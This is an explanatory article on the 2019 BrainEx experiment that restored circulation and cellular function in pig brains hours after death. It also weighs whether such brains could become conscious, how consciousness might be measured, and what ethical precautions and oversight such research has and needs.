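# The BrainEx pig-brain experiment and the risk of creating consciousness by accident

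## What did the BrainEx experiment do, and what did it restore?

*Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in the neuroscientist Nenad Sestan's laboratory at Yale School of Medicine. The researchers connected the brains of slaughtered pigs to BrainEx, a system of pumps, filters and artificial blood, four hours after the animals died. Over the next six hours, circulation, energy use and several activities of individual cells returned. These results cast doubt on the belief, held until recently by most doctors and neuroscientists, that a mammal's brain cells die within minutes of losing their blood supply and cannot be revived. The researchers had anaesthetics ready in case brain-wide electrical activity of the kind that accompanies consciousness appeared, but the electrodes detected none.

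The old belief rested on well-established physiology. When blood flow stops, the brain loses oxygen, electrical activity and consciousness within seconds, and its small stores of glucose and of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, run out within minutes. *Pig brains partially revived hours after death* (Greshko, 2019) explains that carbon dioxide then makes the blood in the brain more acidic, the signalling chemical glutamate leaks out in toxic amounts, and enzymes begin to break down nerve tissue. The belief also mattered in law, because one of the two legal definitions of death is the irreversible loss of all brain function (Scientific American, *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive*).

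Earlier findings had already given reasons to doubt it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that process chemical energy, can still work in human brain tissue ten hours after death. The brains of cats and macaques had recovered after an hour without circulation, and a woman whose body temperature had fallen to about 18°C made a complete neurological recovery. Based on findings like these, Vrselja and colleagues hypothesized that some molecular and cellular functions of an intact brain might be partly recoverable hours after death under the right conditions.

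Perfusion means pumping a fluid, called the perfusate, through an organ's blood vessels to supply oxygen and nutrients and remove waste. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and electrocorticography (ECoG) records it from electrodes placed on the brain's surface. Both detect global electrical activity, which is the coordinated activity of many neurons, because the firing of a single cell is far too faint to show.

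Consciousness means having any subjective experience, and some scientists and ethicists use "awareness" in the same sense. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature whose only experiences were of patches of light that felt neither good nor bad would be conscious but not sentient.

### From the slaughterhouse to the pump

The brains came from domestic pigs, six to eight months old, raised for food. The slaughterhouse stunned the animals with an electric shock and bled them to death under ordinary US rules, so no pig died for the study. After decapitation, the researchers isolated the two common carotid arteries, which supply the head, and fitted connectors to them. This took about ten minutes, during which the brain was still warm and had no oxygen.

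They then flushed the head for half an hour with eight litres of saline at 20°C containing the anticoagulant heparin. The flush cleared out the blood and cooled the brain. The team kept the head on ice during the journey to the laboratory and throughout the surgery, except for about 30 minutes at room temperature while they opened the skull.

The surgery separated the brain and its blood supply from the rest of the head just above the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brainstem. The surgeons tied off or cauterised the arteries that would have carried fluid elsewhere and left the internal carotids open. They cut away all of the skull except its base. They cut the cranial nerves, so no painful signal from outside could reach the brain. By the end of the surgery, the temperature at the brain's outer membrane was between 12 and 15°C.

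Four hours after death, the team connected the carotid arteries to BrainEx. A centrifugal pump drove the perfusate round a closed circuit, and a pulse generator made the flow pulse 72 times a minute, like a heart. Other parts of the circuit added gases and filtered out waste, much as a dialysis machine does. The brain sat in a humid, temperature-controlled chamber. The team warmed it from 25°C to 37°C at 6°C an hour and stopped the perfusion after six hours, ten hours after death.

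The six-hour limit came from the control brains, which received a simpler fluid and had no flow left by then, while flow in the BrainEx brains still looked normal. Prada (2026) reports in *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive* that a startup, Bexorg, has since used the BrainEx platform to perfuse more than 700 donated human brains under anaesthesia, for roughly 24 hours each.

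### What "four hours after death" leaves out

Axios' *Scientists revive some brain cells in pigs* (2019) put "four hours after death" in its headline, presenting the interval as what made the result remarkable. The interval is accurate, but readers will overestimate what the experiment overcame if they imagine that the brain was left warm and untouched for those four hours.

By a rough calculation from the temperatures, the brains spent a little over four of the ten hours at or near body temperature. Warming from 25°C to 37°C at 6°C an hour takes two hours, which leaves four of the six hours of perfusion at 37°C, and the brains were also warm for ten minutes at the slaughterhouse. They had oxygen for nearly all of their warm hours. They spent the remaining time, just under six hours, cooling, cold or warming up again. Cold slows the chemistry that destroys a brain without oxygen, and doctors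 have long known that it protects brain tissue.

Nair-Collins (2021), in *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*, makes this point most forcefully. The Yale team described its conditions as "normothermic" (at normal body temperature), and NIMH's *NIH BRAIN Initiative Tool May Transform How Scientists Study Brain Structure* repeated the description. But 37°C is normal for a human. A pig's core temperature averages about 39°C, and brains usually run warmer than the body's core, so by that standard the pig brains were mildly hypothermic even at their warmest. The two-degree shortfall seems less important than the fact that "normothermic" describes the later hours of perfusion but not the four hours before it, when the brains went without oxygen.

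It is hard to say exactly how much difference the early flush and the ice made, but research on other animals gives some idea. When the brain goes without circulation for a while, its blood vessels tend to become blocked, so fluid can't get through even when pressure returns. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of this effect and found that perfusion worsens as the interval lengthens, with no consistent sharp cut-off. In one set of rabbits, the whole brain could still be perfused after less than five minutes without circulation, but about half of it could not after 15. A study of only three pigs put the limit at around 14 minutes. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues work for brain-preservation organisations, which they declare as an interest.

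The BrainEx brains were flushed after about ten minutes, within even the pig estimate. Cooling extends the window further. Piglets cooled to 18°C before an hour without circulation still had measurable blood flow in every region of the brain afterwards. So the experiment does not show that a brain left warm for four hours can recover anything. Testing that would need a design closer to the pig experiments in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, in which the warm interval ran from cardiac arrest to the start of perfusion.

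Nair-Collins has two further objections. The first, which seems right, is that the flush removed clots and toxic by-products that would stay in the head of a patient whose heart had stopped, so the pig results are weaker evidence about resuscitation. The second is that the slaughterhouse stunned the pigs with a device that strikes the head, so every brain was already injured. The original paper describes only an electric shock, and if that is correct, the second objection is much weaker.

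### The perfusate and the four groups

The BrainEx perfusate is based on a commercial product made with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Because the perfusate contains no cells, it cannot clot as blood does, and no blood cells can get stuck in damaged capillaries. The team made it slightly concentrated to limit how much water the brain absorbed, and added tiny particles that show up on ultrasound. It also contained drugs that interrupt the processes by which injured cells die.

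The other ingredients included neuronal activity blockers, drugs that reduce the firing of neurons. According to Greshko, they helped to ensure that the brains would not "wake up", and they improved the odds of healing by resting the cells. Because the blockers both protected the tissue and quietened it, the electrical recordings are harder to interpret.

The team compared four groups of brains.

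| Group | Treatment in the first hours | Fluid pumped from hour four | Age of tissue when examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainEx | Flushed, then kept on ice | BrainEx perfusate for six hours | 10 hours after death |
| Control fluid | Flushed, then kept on ice | Simpler fluid without haemoglobin for six hours | 10 hours after death |
| One-hour | Flushed, then kept on ice | None | 1 hour after death |
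| Ten-hour | No flush, room temperature | None | 10 hours after death |

The one-hour brains represent the freshest tissue the team could practically obtain. The ten-hour brains contrast most strikingly with the BrainEx brains, and news pictures of the study tended to show one of each side by side. That comparison makes the machine look more effective than it was, because the ten-hour brains had gone without the flush and the ice as well as the perfusion.

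The control-fluid brains are a fairer comparison because they went through the same surgery, cooling and pumping. They still swelled and fell apart, so early cooling was not enough to keep a brain intact through six hours of warm perfusion. The design cannot show which ingredient of the BrainEx perfusate kept the brains intact. It also had no group that was flushed and kept on ice for the full ten hours without pumping, which would have shown how much cold alone preserves.

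Accounts of the study also differ over how many brains it used. Nair-Collins writes of about 300 pigs, and Greshko of 32 brains. The figure of 300 covers the whole project, including the years spent developing the surgery, the device and the fluid. The 32 are the brains that received BrainEx perfusion once the method was settled, and the published results come from these and their matched controls. Most tests used three to six brains per group.

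### What came back

Circulation was the function that most clearly returned. In 15 brains, ultrasound showed strong flow through the main arteries, with a healthy pattern for the full six hours. The smallest vessels were open too, since electron microscopy of three brains showed perfusate in nearly all the capillaries the team examined. The vessels could also still respond to nimodipine, a drug that widens them. When the researchers gave it to three brains, flow through the artery they were monitoring rose even though they held the pressure constant.

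BrainEx preserved the tissue well. Brain scans, from only two brains per group, showed normal anatomy in the BrainEx group. Water content, measured in three brains per group, did not differ significantly between the BrainEx and one-hour brains. The cell counts are better supported, with six brains per group. In the hippocampus, a region that is damaged early when oxygen runs short, the density of neurons was about the same in BrainEx brains as in one-hour brains and much lower in the other two groups. BrainEx brains also had a smaller share of swollen neurons than any other group, including the one-hour brains, and the lowest level of a protein that marks programmed cell death.

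Vrselja and colleagues found broken membranes and small cavities inside cells in all four groups, including the brains treated with BrainEx. The brain's immune cells had also taken on a shape that suggests they were reacting to injury. Some kinds of cell death begin only three days or more after the brain loses oxygen, so a six-hour experiment could not show that the cells would have lived. The pigs were also young, and the researchers acknowledge that young brains may recover better than older ones.

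An immune test showed that cells in the BrainEx brains could still detect an irritant and react to it, whereas intact structure alone could mean only that the perfusate was a good preservative. At the four-hour mark, the researchers injected the front of the cortex with lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial substance that provokes inflammation. Six hours later, they measured the chemical signals that immune cells release in response. Levels of four of these signals were higher in the BrainEx brains than in the control-fluid and ten-hour brains, with three brains in each group.

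The brains were also using energy again, though their metabolism was not quite normal. Every hour, the team sampled the fluid entering and leaving four of the brains. Oxygen and glucose fell on the way through, and carbon dioxide rose. At 37°C, each 100 grams of brain consumed about 2 millilitres of oxygen and 6.5 milligrams of glucose a minute. The oxygen figure is close to published values for living pigs, but the glucose figure is high. Completely burning a molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, so 2 millilitres of oxygen could burn only about 2.7 of the 6.5 milligrams. The team suggests that cells were refilling their stores or making energy without oxygen, as brains recovering from a long interruption in blood flow are known to do.

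Christof Koch, then director of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told Greshko he was surprised that the neurons could still fire. The team observed this firing in tissue removed from the perfused brain. After the six hours of perfusion, they removed the hippocampus, cut it into slices 0.3 millimetres thick, let the slices rest for at least an hour in oxygenated fluid, and recorded from single cells through fine glass pipettes. All the neurons they recorded fired repeatedly when the pipette delivered a current. The cells also showed small spontaneous currents, a sign that signals were still crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons.

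The sample was five neurons from three brains. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* rightly describes the evidence of synaptic activity as coming from a small number of neurons in vitro, meaning in a dish. Preparing the slices had washed out the neuronal activity blockers, so the cells were freer to fire in the dish than in the brain. The team compared its readings with published values for healthy neurons, not with the other three groups. The firing shows that the neurons were viable at ten hours, but it does not show how much BrainEx contributed to that, since other laboratories had already recorded from slices of brain taken hours after death.

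### The flat recordings

The team saw no global electrical activity before perfusion, during rewarming or at any point in the six hours. They monitored the brain with a grid of 20 electrodes over the upper cortex and a commercial monitor designed for hospital use. Vrselja and colleagues conclude that any signals individual neurons exchanged were too weak or too disorganised to produce detectable network activity. They add that the blockers may have suppressed this activity, and that longer perfusion would be needed to find out whether the system could restore it.

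The researchers distinguish the recovery of activity in cells from the recovery of integrated brain function, and they write that their results "should not be extrapolated to signify resurgence of normal brain function". Sestan told KQED (2019), "This is not a living brain, but it is a cellularly active brain."

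## Could the brains have been conscious, and how would anyone know?

The pig brains were very probably not conscious during the six hours of perfusion. A conscious mammal's brain produces global electrical activity, and neither of the team's two monitors detected any. It is much less clear whether the brains could have become conscious under other conditions, because no group received the BrainEx perfusate without its neuronal activity blockers.

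The hospital monitor, a type used to judge depth of anaesthesia, worked independently of the electrode grid. Vrselja and colleagues also reviewed the grid recordings at several filter settings to catch very slow and very fast waves that ordinary settings would hide. Farahany, Greely and Giattino wrote in *Part-Revived Pig Brains Raise Slew of Ethical Quandaries*, a commentary published with the study, that any recovery of sentience should have produced at least low-amplitude waves between 8 and 30 cycles per second, but there were none.

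The grid covered only the upper surface of the cortex, while the neurons that later fired in slices came from the hippocampus, deep inside the brain. Activity confined to a small, deep region might have escaped both monitors. On most accounts of consciousness, such activity would not be enough. But some scientists think the upper brainstem can support basic feelings without the cortex, and for them an inactive cortex is weaker evidence that the brains were not conscious.

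### Why were the recordings flat?

Neurons fired in brain slices that no longer contained the blockers, but this does not show that a whole brain would have become active without them. A single neuron can fire by itself, whereas global electrical activity requires large numbers of neurons to act together over long distances. The slices had also rested in fresh fluid, so the absence of the blockers was not the only change.

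The blockers do little to weaken the case that these particular brains were unconscious, since the neurons were quiet even if the drugs were the reason. But the drugs make it unclear whether the brains had lost the capacity for consciousness or were only prevented from using it.

Farahany and colleagues offer four possible explanations of the flat recordings, and more than one could be true.

The pigs' brains may have permanently lost the capacity for global activity when the animals died. They had gone without circulation for four hours, compared with one hour for the cats and macaques that recovered in earlier studies.

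Without the drugs that blocked neural activity, the electrodes might have detected electrical activity in the pig brains. In isolated guinea pig brains perfused without such blockers, electrical signals still crossed chains of several synapses. However, those brains were cold and had spent almost no time without circulation beforehand.

Six hours of perfusion may not be long enough for electrical activity to return. Vrselja and colleagues cite earlier animal studies in which the longer a brain had gone without blood, the longer its electrical activity took to return. Farahany and colleagues point to patients cooled after a heart attack, who seem to need at least 24 hours of treatment. According to The Transmitter, the Yale team planned longer perfusions to test whether consciousness could return, and meant to suppress it quickly if it did.

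The brains may have stayed silent because they needed a jolt to restart, as a stopped heart does. Genetic Literacy Project's *Can death be reversed?* (2019) raises the idea of "a sort of cortical defibrillator". This explanation has the least support, since Farahany and colleagues cite no experiment in which a jolt restarted a silent brain. Healthy cortex does not seem to need one. When researchers isolate a slab of living animal cortex from the rest of the brain, it produces occasional bursts of activity by itself, and a slab about 3 by 2 centimetres settles into a slow rhythm of roughly one wave a second.

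The slabs also show that isolation alone does not silence cortex, so something else must have silenced the pig brains. Damage and drugs are the obvious possible causes, but the published data cannot distinguish their effects.

Early news of the project left it unclear how long the brains were maintained. Sestan described the work at a meeting of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on 28 March 2018, and MIT Technology Review reported it on 25 April. Offord's *Researchers Succeed in Keeping Disembodied Pig Brains Alive* relayed that report under a line that read the organs "showed neural activity for up to 36 hours". If some brains did run for 36 hours with a flat EEG, that would count against the explanation that six hours was too short. But the published paper gives no results beyond six hours.

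### The false alarm

In 2018 it became public that researchers in the laboratory had seen what looked like an EEG signal from a perfused brain, which proved to be equipment noise. By the time of the NIH meeting, Sestan was relying on newer recordings from the brain's surface. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Are Giving Dead Brains New Life. What Could Go Wrong?* (2019), he said he was confident that the brains were "not aware of anything".

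False signals are a particular hazard in this kind of experiment. Electrodes pick up voltages of millionths of a volt, and a brain on BrainEx sits among pumps, heaters and control electronics. The pulse generator beats 1.2 times a second, which is about the frequency of the slow waves of deep sleep, so movement at that rate could look like a brain rhythm unless someone checked it against the pump. A false alarm would waste an experiment and perhaps some anaesthetic, but a missed signal could let an animal suffer unnoticed, so it makes sense to react to a doubtful signal first and investigate it afterwards.

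### Islands of awareness

If a later experiment did produce a real signal, the brain would still have no eyes, ears or muscles, and some philosophers doubt that anything so cut off could be conscious. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini argued that scientists should take the possibility seriously. They define an island of awareness as a conscious state that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through motor output.

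They build the argument from cases of partial disconnection. People who go blind can still have visual dreams and hallucinations, so consciousness does not need input from the eyes. People with locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the brainstem cuts almost all the nerve fibres that control movement, are plainly conscious, and some communicate by blinking. A few lose even this ability, but there is no reason to think they also lose consciousness.

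Other conditions limit both sensory input and movement. The sleeping brain largely shuts out the senses and paralyses the muscles, yet people dream. The anaesthetic ketamine can block sensation well enough for surgery while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients can become so unresponsive that they seem brain-dead, and some who recover remember having been vividly conscious. An island of awareness would be the extreme case, in which a conscious brain has no sensory input and no control over a body.

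The argument is weakest where it moves from these cases to a completely disconnected brain. In each of these cases, some connection remains or later returns, and researchers know about the experiences largely because people described them afterwards. All these brains also had a living body and a history of contact with the world, whereas a pig brain on BrainEx would have only the history. Still, it is hard to see why the possibility of a later report should affect whether someone is conscious now.

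Bayne and colleagues suggest looking for islands of awareness in brains outside the skull, surgically disconnected hemispheres and neural organoids. They say the BrainEx results are not direct evidence of awareness, but that the question of awareness "would immediately arise" if someone repeated the experiment at body temperature without the blockers and saw organised activity.

Theories of consciousness differ on the answer. Externalists hold that consciousness consists partly of the brain's interaction with the body and environment. The other three theories below locate it in the brain alone. The middle column lists Bayne and colleagues' predictions, and the last column applies them to the BrainEx recordings.

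| Theory | When an isolated brain would be conscious | What flat recordings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Probably never | Not conscious, whatever the electrodes detect |
| Higher-order theories | When a system that represents the brain's own mental states is active | Very probably not conscious |
| Global neuronal workspace | When activity suddenly spreads across frontal and parietal circuits, or their equivalents | Not conscious |
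| Integrated information theory | To a degree set by Φ (phi), a measure of the brain's causal power over itself | Less certain |

The last row is less certain because Φ depends on how neurons can affect one another, not only on whether they are firing. A silent brain could in principle score above zero if its neurons were ready to respond, but blockers that stopped them from responding would lower the score. Researchers would have to test how the neurons respond, not just record their activity, to find out.

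### Measuring consciousness without a response

Doctors usually judge whether someone is conscious from what the person does, which is impossible with an isolated brain. Farahany and colleagues point out that EEG activity alone would not prove that a brain was conscious, because people under general anaesthesia nearly always show it too. Like Bayne and colleagues, they look instead to the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how the brain reacts when something disturbs it.

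The test works in five steps:

1. A magnetic coil held near the head delivers a brief pulse, which makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire. This technique is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS).
2. EEG electrodes record how the activity spreads during the next fraction of a second. Researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the results to remove background noise.
3. For each location in the cortex and each instant, a computer writes 1 if the response stands out from the background and 0 if it does not. This produces a grid of ones and zeros.
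4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The computer divides that count by the value expected from a random grid with the same share of ones, which gives a score between about 0 and 1.

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy of the ones and zeros, which is highest when there are equal numbers of each.

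A brain can score low in two ways. If its regions hardly communicate, the response stays near the coil and dies out, leaving a grid that is mostly zeros. If the regions all do the same thing, as they tend to in deep sleep, the grid is repetitive and compresses well. A high score requires many regions that affect one another while each responds in its own way. Many researchers think conscious experience has the same combination of unity and variety.

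PCI suits an isolated brain because the test doesn't rely on the senses to deliver the pulse or on muscles to show the response. It has detected consciousness in people who were disconnected from their surroundings, such as dreamers and patients under ketamine, who could confirm it when they woke. It has also identified conscious patients among people with severe brain injuries who barely responded or did not respond at all. The BrainEx team recorded only spontaneous activity from the whole brains, so none of them has a PCI score.

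Bayne and colleagues accept that even a high PCI score would not show what a brain is experiencing, so PCI bears much more directly on consciousness than on sentience.

### Can the measure be trusted in an isolated brain?

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, doubt that PCI can do even that much. Researchers learned what the scores mean by comparing them with what people said or did. An isolated brain can't say or do anything, so nobody can check whether a given score means the same thing in one.

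They use body temperature to illustrate the problem. A woman at rest with a temperature of 40°C is ill, but that is roughly the normal temperature for birds, so anyone who applied the human scale would mistake a healthy bird for a sick one. Similarly, slices of cortex in a dish score about 0.2 on a version of PCI adapted for slices. That score would indicate unconsciousness in a human, but it isn't obvious what it indicates in a slice.

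Their other objection is that high complexity may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Experience also seems to have features that a single number doesn't measure, such as a first-person point of view. Cecconi and colleagues suggest that suffering may require a sense that an experience is one's own, and PCI does not test for that sense.

Bayne and his co-authors replied in *From Complexity to Consciousness* that a marker need not be a definition. Crying, for example, is a marker of pain but is not pain itself. They agreed that nobody can compare slice scores directly with human ones, because the techniques and scales differ. But they argued that anyone who thinks animals are conscious already relies on markers that researchers first checked in humans. They added that isolated brains have neurons like those of intact mammals, so doubts about whether other materials can support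 consciousness do not apply. Finally, they trust complexity partly because it helps explain features of experience, such as its unity and richness, and not only because it correlates with what people report.

The reply is more convincing for a whole pig brain than for a slice or an organoid, because researchers could measure PCI in living pigs that were awake, asleep and anaesthetised, and use those scores to interpret the score of a perfused brain. That would deal with the bird problem, but damage from hours without oxygen might change the relation between complexity and consciousness in ways that researchers could not discover by studying healthy pigs. The reply also does not show that complexity is sufficient for consciousness. A high score would be a good reason to treat a brain as possibly conscious, but not to be certain that it was.

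### Isolated hemispheres in living people

The closest human cases come from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain, but leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient lives with the other hemisphere, and nobody can ask the disconnected one whether it is conscious.

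In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, compared EEG recordings of ten awake children from the year before surgery with recordings from about 7 to 35 months after it. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the side and back of the brain in the other three.

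Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply EEG strength falls from slow waves to fast ones. The exponent becomes more negative as slow waves dominate, and it tracks loss of consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia. After surgery, it fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly on the connected side. Compared with 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex looked like a brain in the deeper stages of dreamless sleep, although the patients were awake.

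The activity only partly resembled sleep. The slow waves were weaker and longer than in natural sleep, and the isolated cortex had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Activity in the diseased cortex had also been somewhat slow before the operation.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness was probably absent or reduced, and they are right not to make a stronger claim. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report having had no experience only about 70 per cent of the time, according to a survey the team cites. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves.

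A second study at first seems to point the other way. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI, which follows changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream, remember or think about themselves.

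The isolated hemispheres still had the network, and activity in its regions rose and fell together much as it did in the volunteers. In two patients whom the team had also scanned before surgery, a single network had split into one on each side. But the finding rests on only eight isolated hemispheres, because in the others the original disease had destroyed too much of the relevant tissue. Normally, certain other regions become less active when this network becomes more active. The isolated hemispheres had lost much of this opposition, as also happens when people lose consciousness.

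Bauer and colleagues describe the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues had already noted that it can persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep, so its presence is weak evidence of consciousness. The EEG result deserves more weight, and the two studies are compatible because a hemisphere in something like deep sleep could show both patterns. Bauer and colleagues suggest measuring PCI next, which would require care because stimulating cortex prone to epilepsy could be risky.

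These hemispheres are an imperfect guide to the pig brains. They had a continuous blood supply and no blockers, but they had lost the thalamus and brainstem, which help keep the cortex awake. The pig brains had gone hours without oxygen but kept the thalamus and the upper brainstem. If a pig brain recovered well, it might be more likely to wake than an isolated hemisphere, so the sleep-like result in children is only limited reassurance.

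### Later experiments with pig brains

Later work has shown that perfused pig brains can produce electrical activity after a shorter time without circulation than in BrainEx. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) describes experiments in Guangzhou in which activity returned after as long as 50 minutes without circulation. Adding a pig's liver to the circuit improved the result, presumably because the liver cleaned and adjusted the blood.

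In 2022, Sestan's laboratory got a different result with OrganEx, a whole-body version of BrainEx. The researchers stopped the pigs' hearts, waited an hour, and then perfused the bodies for six hours. Cells recovered in several organs, but the brain showed no organised electrical activity. The time without blood was similar in both experiments, so it cannot fully explain the different results. The fluids, the drugs and the liver all differed, and any of them might matter.

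Researchers at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center avoided the delay between death and restored circulation by using a living pig. The pig was under anaesthesia when they separated its brain's blood flow from the body's, according to Mousehub's *A Pig's Brain Transcended Its Body, Surging to Life on Its Own*. ZME Science reports that their device kept blood circulating through the isolated brain for five hours. The brain continued to function, which shows that a machine can take over from the heart but not that it can revive a dead brain.

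The Guangzhou brains come closest to the case that Bayne and colleagues imagined, in which an isolated brain becomes active again after its circulation has stopped. Such electrical activity would not show that the brains were conscious, just as it does not in an anaesthetised patient. But it does mean that a perfused pig brain can become electrically active, so researchers can no longer count on a flat recording to rule out consciousness.

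## What precautions were taken, and were they enough?

The Yale team's precautions were probably enough for the experiment it ran, because the brains stayed electrically silent and the perfusate contained drugs that helped keep them that way. The plan for a brain that became active was weaker. It relied on someone noticing the activity and suppressing it, and the team never had to use it. No law required these precautions. Bexorg, the company that now perfuses human brains, reportedly anaesthetises them in advance, but it has published little about who oversees the work.

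### The plan for an unexpected signal

Vrselja and colleagues write that they did not aim to maintain awareness in an isolated brain, even if it returned. This policy cost them little, since they wanted the system for work that does not need brain-wide activity, such as tracing long connections between regions and studying how drugs penetrate the brain. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Keep general anaesthetics at hand during the perfusion.
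2. Watch the electrical recordings from before the pump starts until it stops.
3. Treat any global electrical activity as a reason to act, without waiting to find out whether it indicates consciousness.
4. Give the anaesthetics, cool the brain to slow its metabolism, or do both, until the recordings are flat again.

Under the plan, the Yale team would have aimed for no EEG activity. This is a stricter standard than ordinary surgical anaesthesia, which leaves nearly all patients with some.

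The team monitored the brains but detected no activity, so they never had to use the anaesthetic or cooling. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how quickly an anaesthetic would silence a perfused brain, or what dose would be needed after hours without oxygen. Cooling would probably have worked more slowly, because the fluid has to draw heat out of the whole brain. A conscious brain could have suffered until the intervention took effect, and for longer if its activity was too deep or too faint for the electrodes to detect.

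Vrselja and colleagues also wrote that any experiment meant to keep a brain globally active, without these measures to suppress the activity, "should be subject to more extensive ethical review". They did not call for a ban. They say that longer perfusions are needed to find out whether global electrical activity can return, but such a study would apparently not need the extra review as long as the researchers stood ready to suppress any activity they saw. It would still be more likely to produce a conscious brain than the original experiment was.

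### Why no animal-care committee had to approve it

The Yale researchers consulted the university committee that reviews research on animals. It decided it did not need to oversee the project because the pigs were raised for food and had died before the study began. The university's Environmental Health and Safety Committee approved the work, but such committees deal with laboratory hazards, not animal welfare.

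Farahany and colleagues explain why two sets of US rules on animal research did not protect the pigs. The Animal Welfare Act of 1966, the only US federal law on the treatment of research animals, can apply to dead animals but excludes those raised for food. The policies of the US Public Health Service, which funds most American animal research, specify no protections after death. Farahany and colleagues think regulators in the European Union and China would almost certainly have reached the same result, since their rules are mainly meant to spare live animals pain and distress.

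These rules make sense if a dead animal can never suffer, but BrainEx made that assumption less certain. Stephen Latham, a Yale bioethicist who co-wrote the BrainEx paper, said in remarks quoted by The Blaze that the work was not animal research because the brain came from an animal that was already dead. But if researchers somehow induced consciousness in it, he said, no existing ethics committee would be equipped to weigh the harms against the benefits.

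The team sought advice that no rule required, consulting Yale bioethicists, NIH officials and the neuroethics working group of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative. The neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger said in Science News' *Living brain tissue experiments raise new kinds of ethical questions* that ethicists had worked with the researchers for a couple of years. Farahany and colleagues thought the team had probably done more than many others would have. That is to the team's credit, but it also means the protection depended on who happened to be running the laboratory.

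### Five questions for later experiments

Farahany and colleagues wanted new guidelines for any study that preserves or restores a whole brain. They listed five questions and gave their own view on most.

| Question | Their view in 2019 |
|---|---|
| How should researchers look for consciousness or sentience? | EEG alone is not enough. Combine it with magnetic stimulation to obtain a PCI score, and perhaps with functional MRI. |
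| Which species should they use? | Be cautious with other mammals, particularly pigs, dogs and primates. |
| Do neuronal activity blockers give enough protection? | Nobody knows. Researchers may need to test perfusion in mice or rats, with and without the blockers. |
| When should they use anaesthetics? | In every follow-on study, for now. |
| How long should a perfusion last? | They proposed no limit, but wanted to know how much recovery is possible so that reviewers can weigh risks and benefits. |

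Mandatory anaesthesia is the strongest of these recommendations. It protects the brain even if the electrodes miss its activity, and it removes the delay between detecting a signal and responding to it.

But anaesthesia makes some of the other questions harder to answer. Researchers cannot tell whether an anaesthetised brain would otherwise have woken, and a low PCI score would be uninformative because the drug could have caused it. The rodent experiments might help to show what the blockers do, but rats and mice can suffer too. Without either the blockers or the anaesthetic, researchers would have to return to something like Yale's original plan of watching for activity and stopping it.

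In the commentary, Farahany and colleagues also asked Yale and the NIH to help other laboratories learn the method, and wanted any follow-up study to be as transparent as the first. They cited the 2005 American guidelines on human embryonic stem cells as a precedent, and wanted the public to help set limits. They wrote that before anyone develops a model using whole human brains, researchers should tell donors what activity might return and how to interpret it.

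### How much caution does uncertain tissue deserve?

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the three commentators, returned to the human case in *Human Brain Surrogates Research* (2021). He discusses four substitutes for a living person's brain: genetically edited animals, animals with some human brain cells, neural organoids, and living human brain tissue kept outside the body. Researchers want these substitutes to resemble a human brain as closely as possible. But if they become "too good", they may deserve some of the same protections that made research on living people difficult.

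The dilemma arises only when the features that make a model useful are also the ones that matter morally, and often they are not. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug reaches the hippocampus needs working blood vessels and living cells, but does not need the brain to feel anything. Research on seizures or anaesthetics probably does require large networks of active neurons, so Greely's worry is hard to avoid there.

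The American Journal of Bioethics published Greely's article with replies, and two of them disagree about precaution. In *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, Żuradzki (2021) points out that researchers might harm a surrogate because they failed to recognise its moral status, but regulators might also block valuable research to protect something without that status. Żuradzki thinks that many writers, including Greely, consider only the first error, and that anyone who would ban research over a very slight chance of harm should explain why they give its benefits so little weight.

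Żuradzki is right that a slight chance that the surrogate has the higher moral status does not by itself justify a ban. Suppose that the research would bring a benefit B, and that it would do harm H if the surrogate has that status, which has probability p. On average, the research is then worth B − pH and a ban is worth zero, so a ban is better only if p is greater than B/H. If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, p would have to be above 1 per cent.

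However, Żuradzki compares only a ban with permission, and in a footnote sets aside the option of limiting research "for simplicity's sake". This omission matters because precautions that sacrifice little of the benefit can be worthwhile at probabilities far too low to justify stopping the work. To use invented percentages, a rule that requires anaesthesia, gives up 5 per cent of the benefit and prevents 90 per cent of the harm is better than unrestricted research once p exceeds 0.05B/0.9H. That is one-eighteenth of the probability needed to justify a ban, or about 0.06 per cent in the same example.

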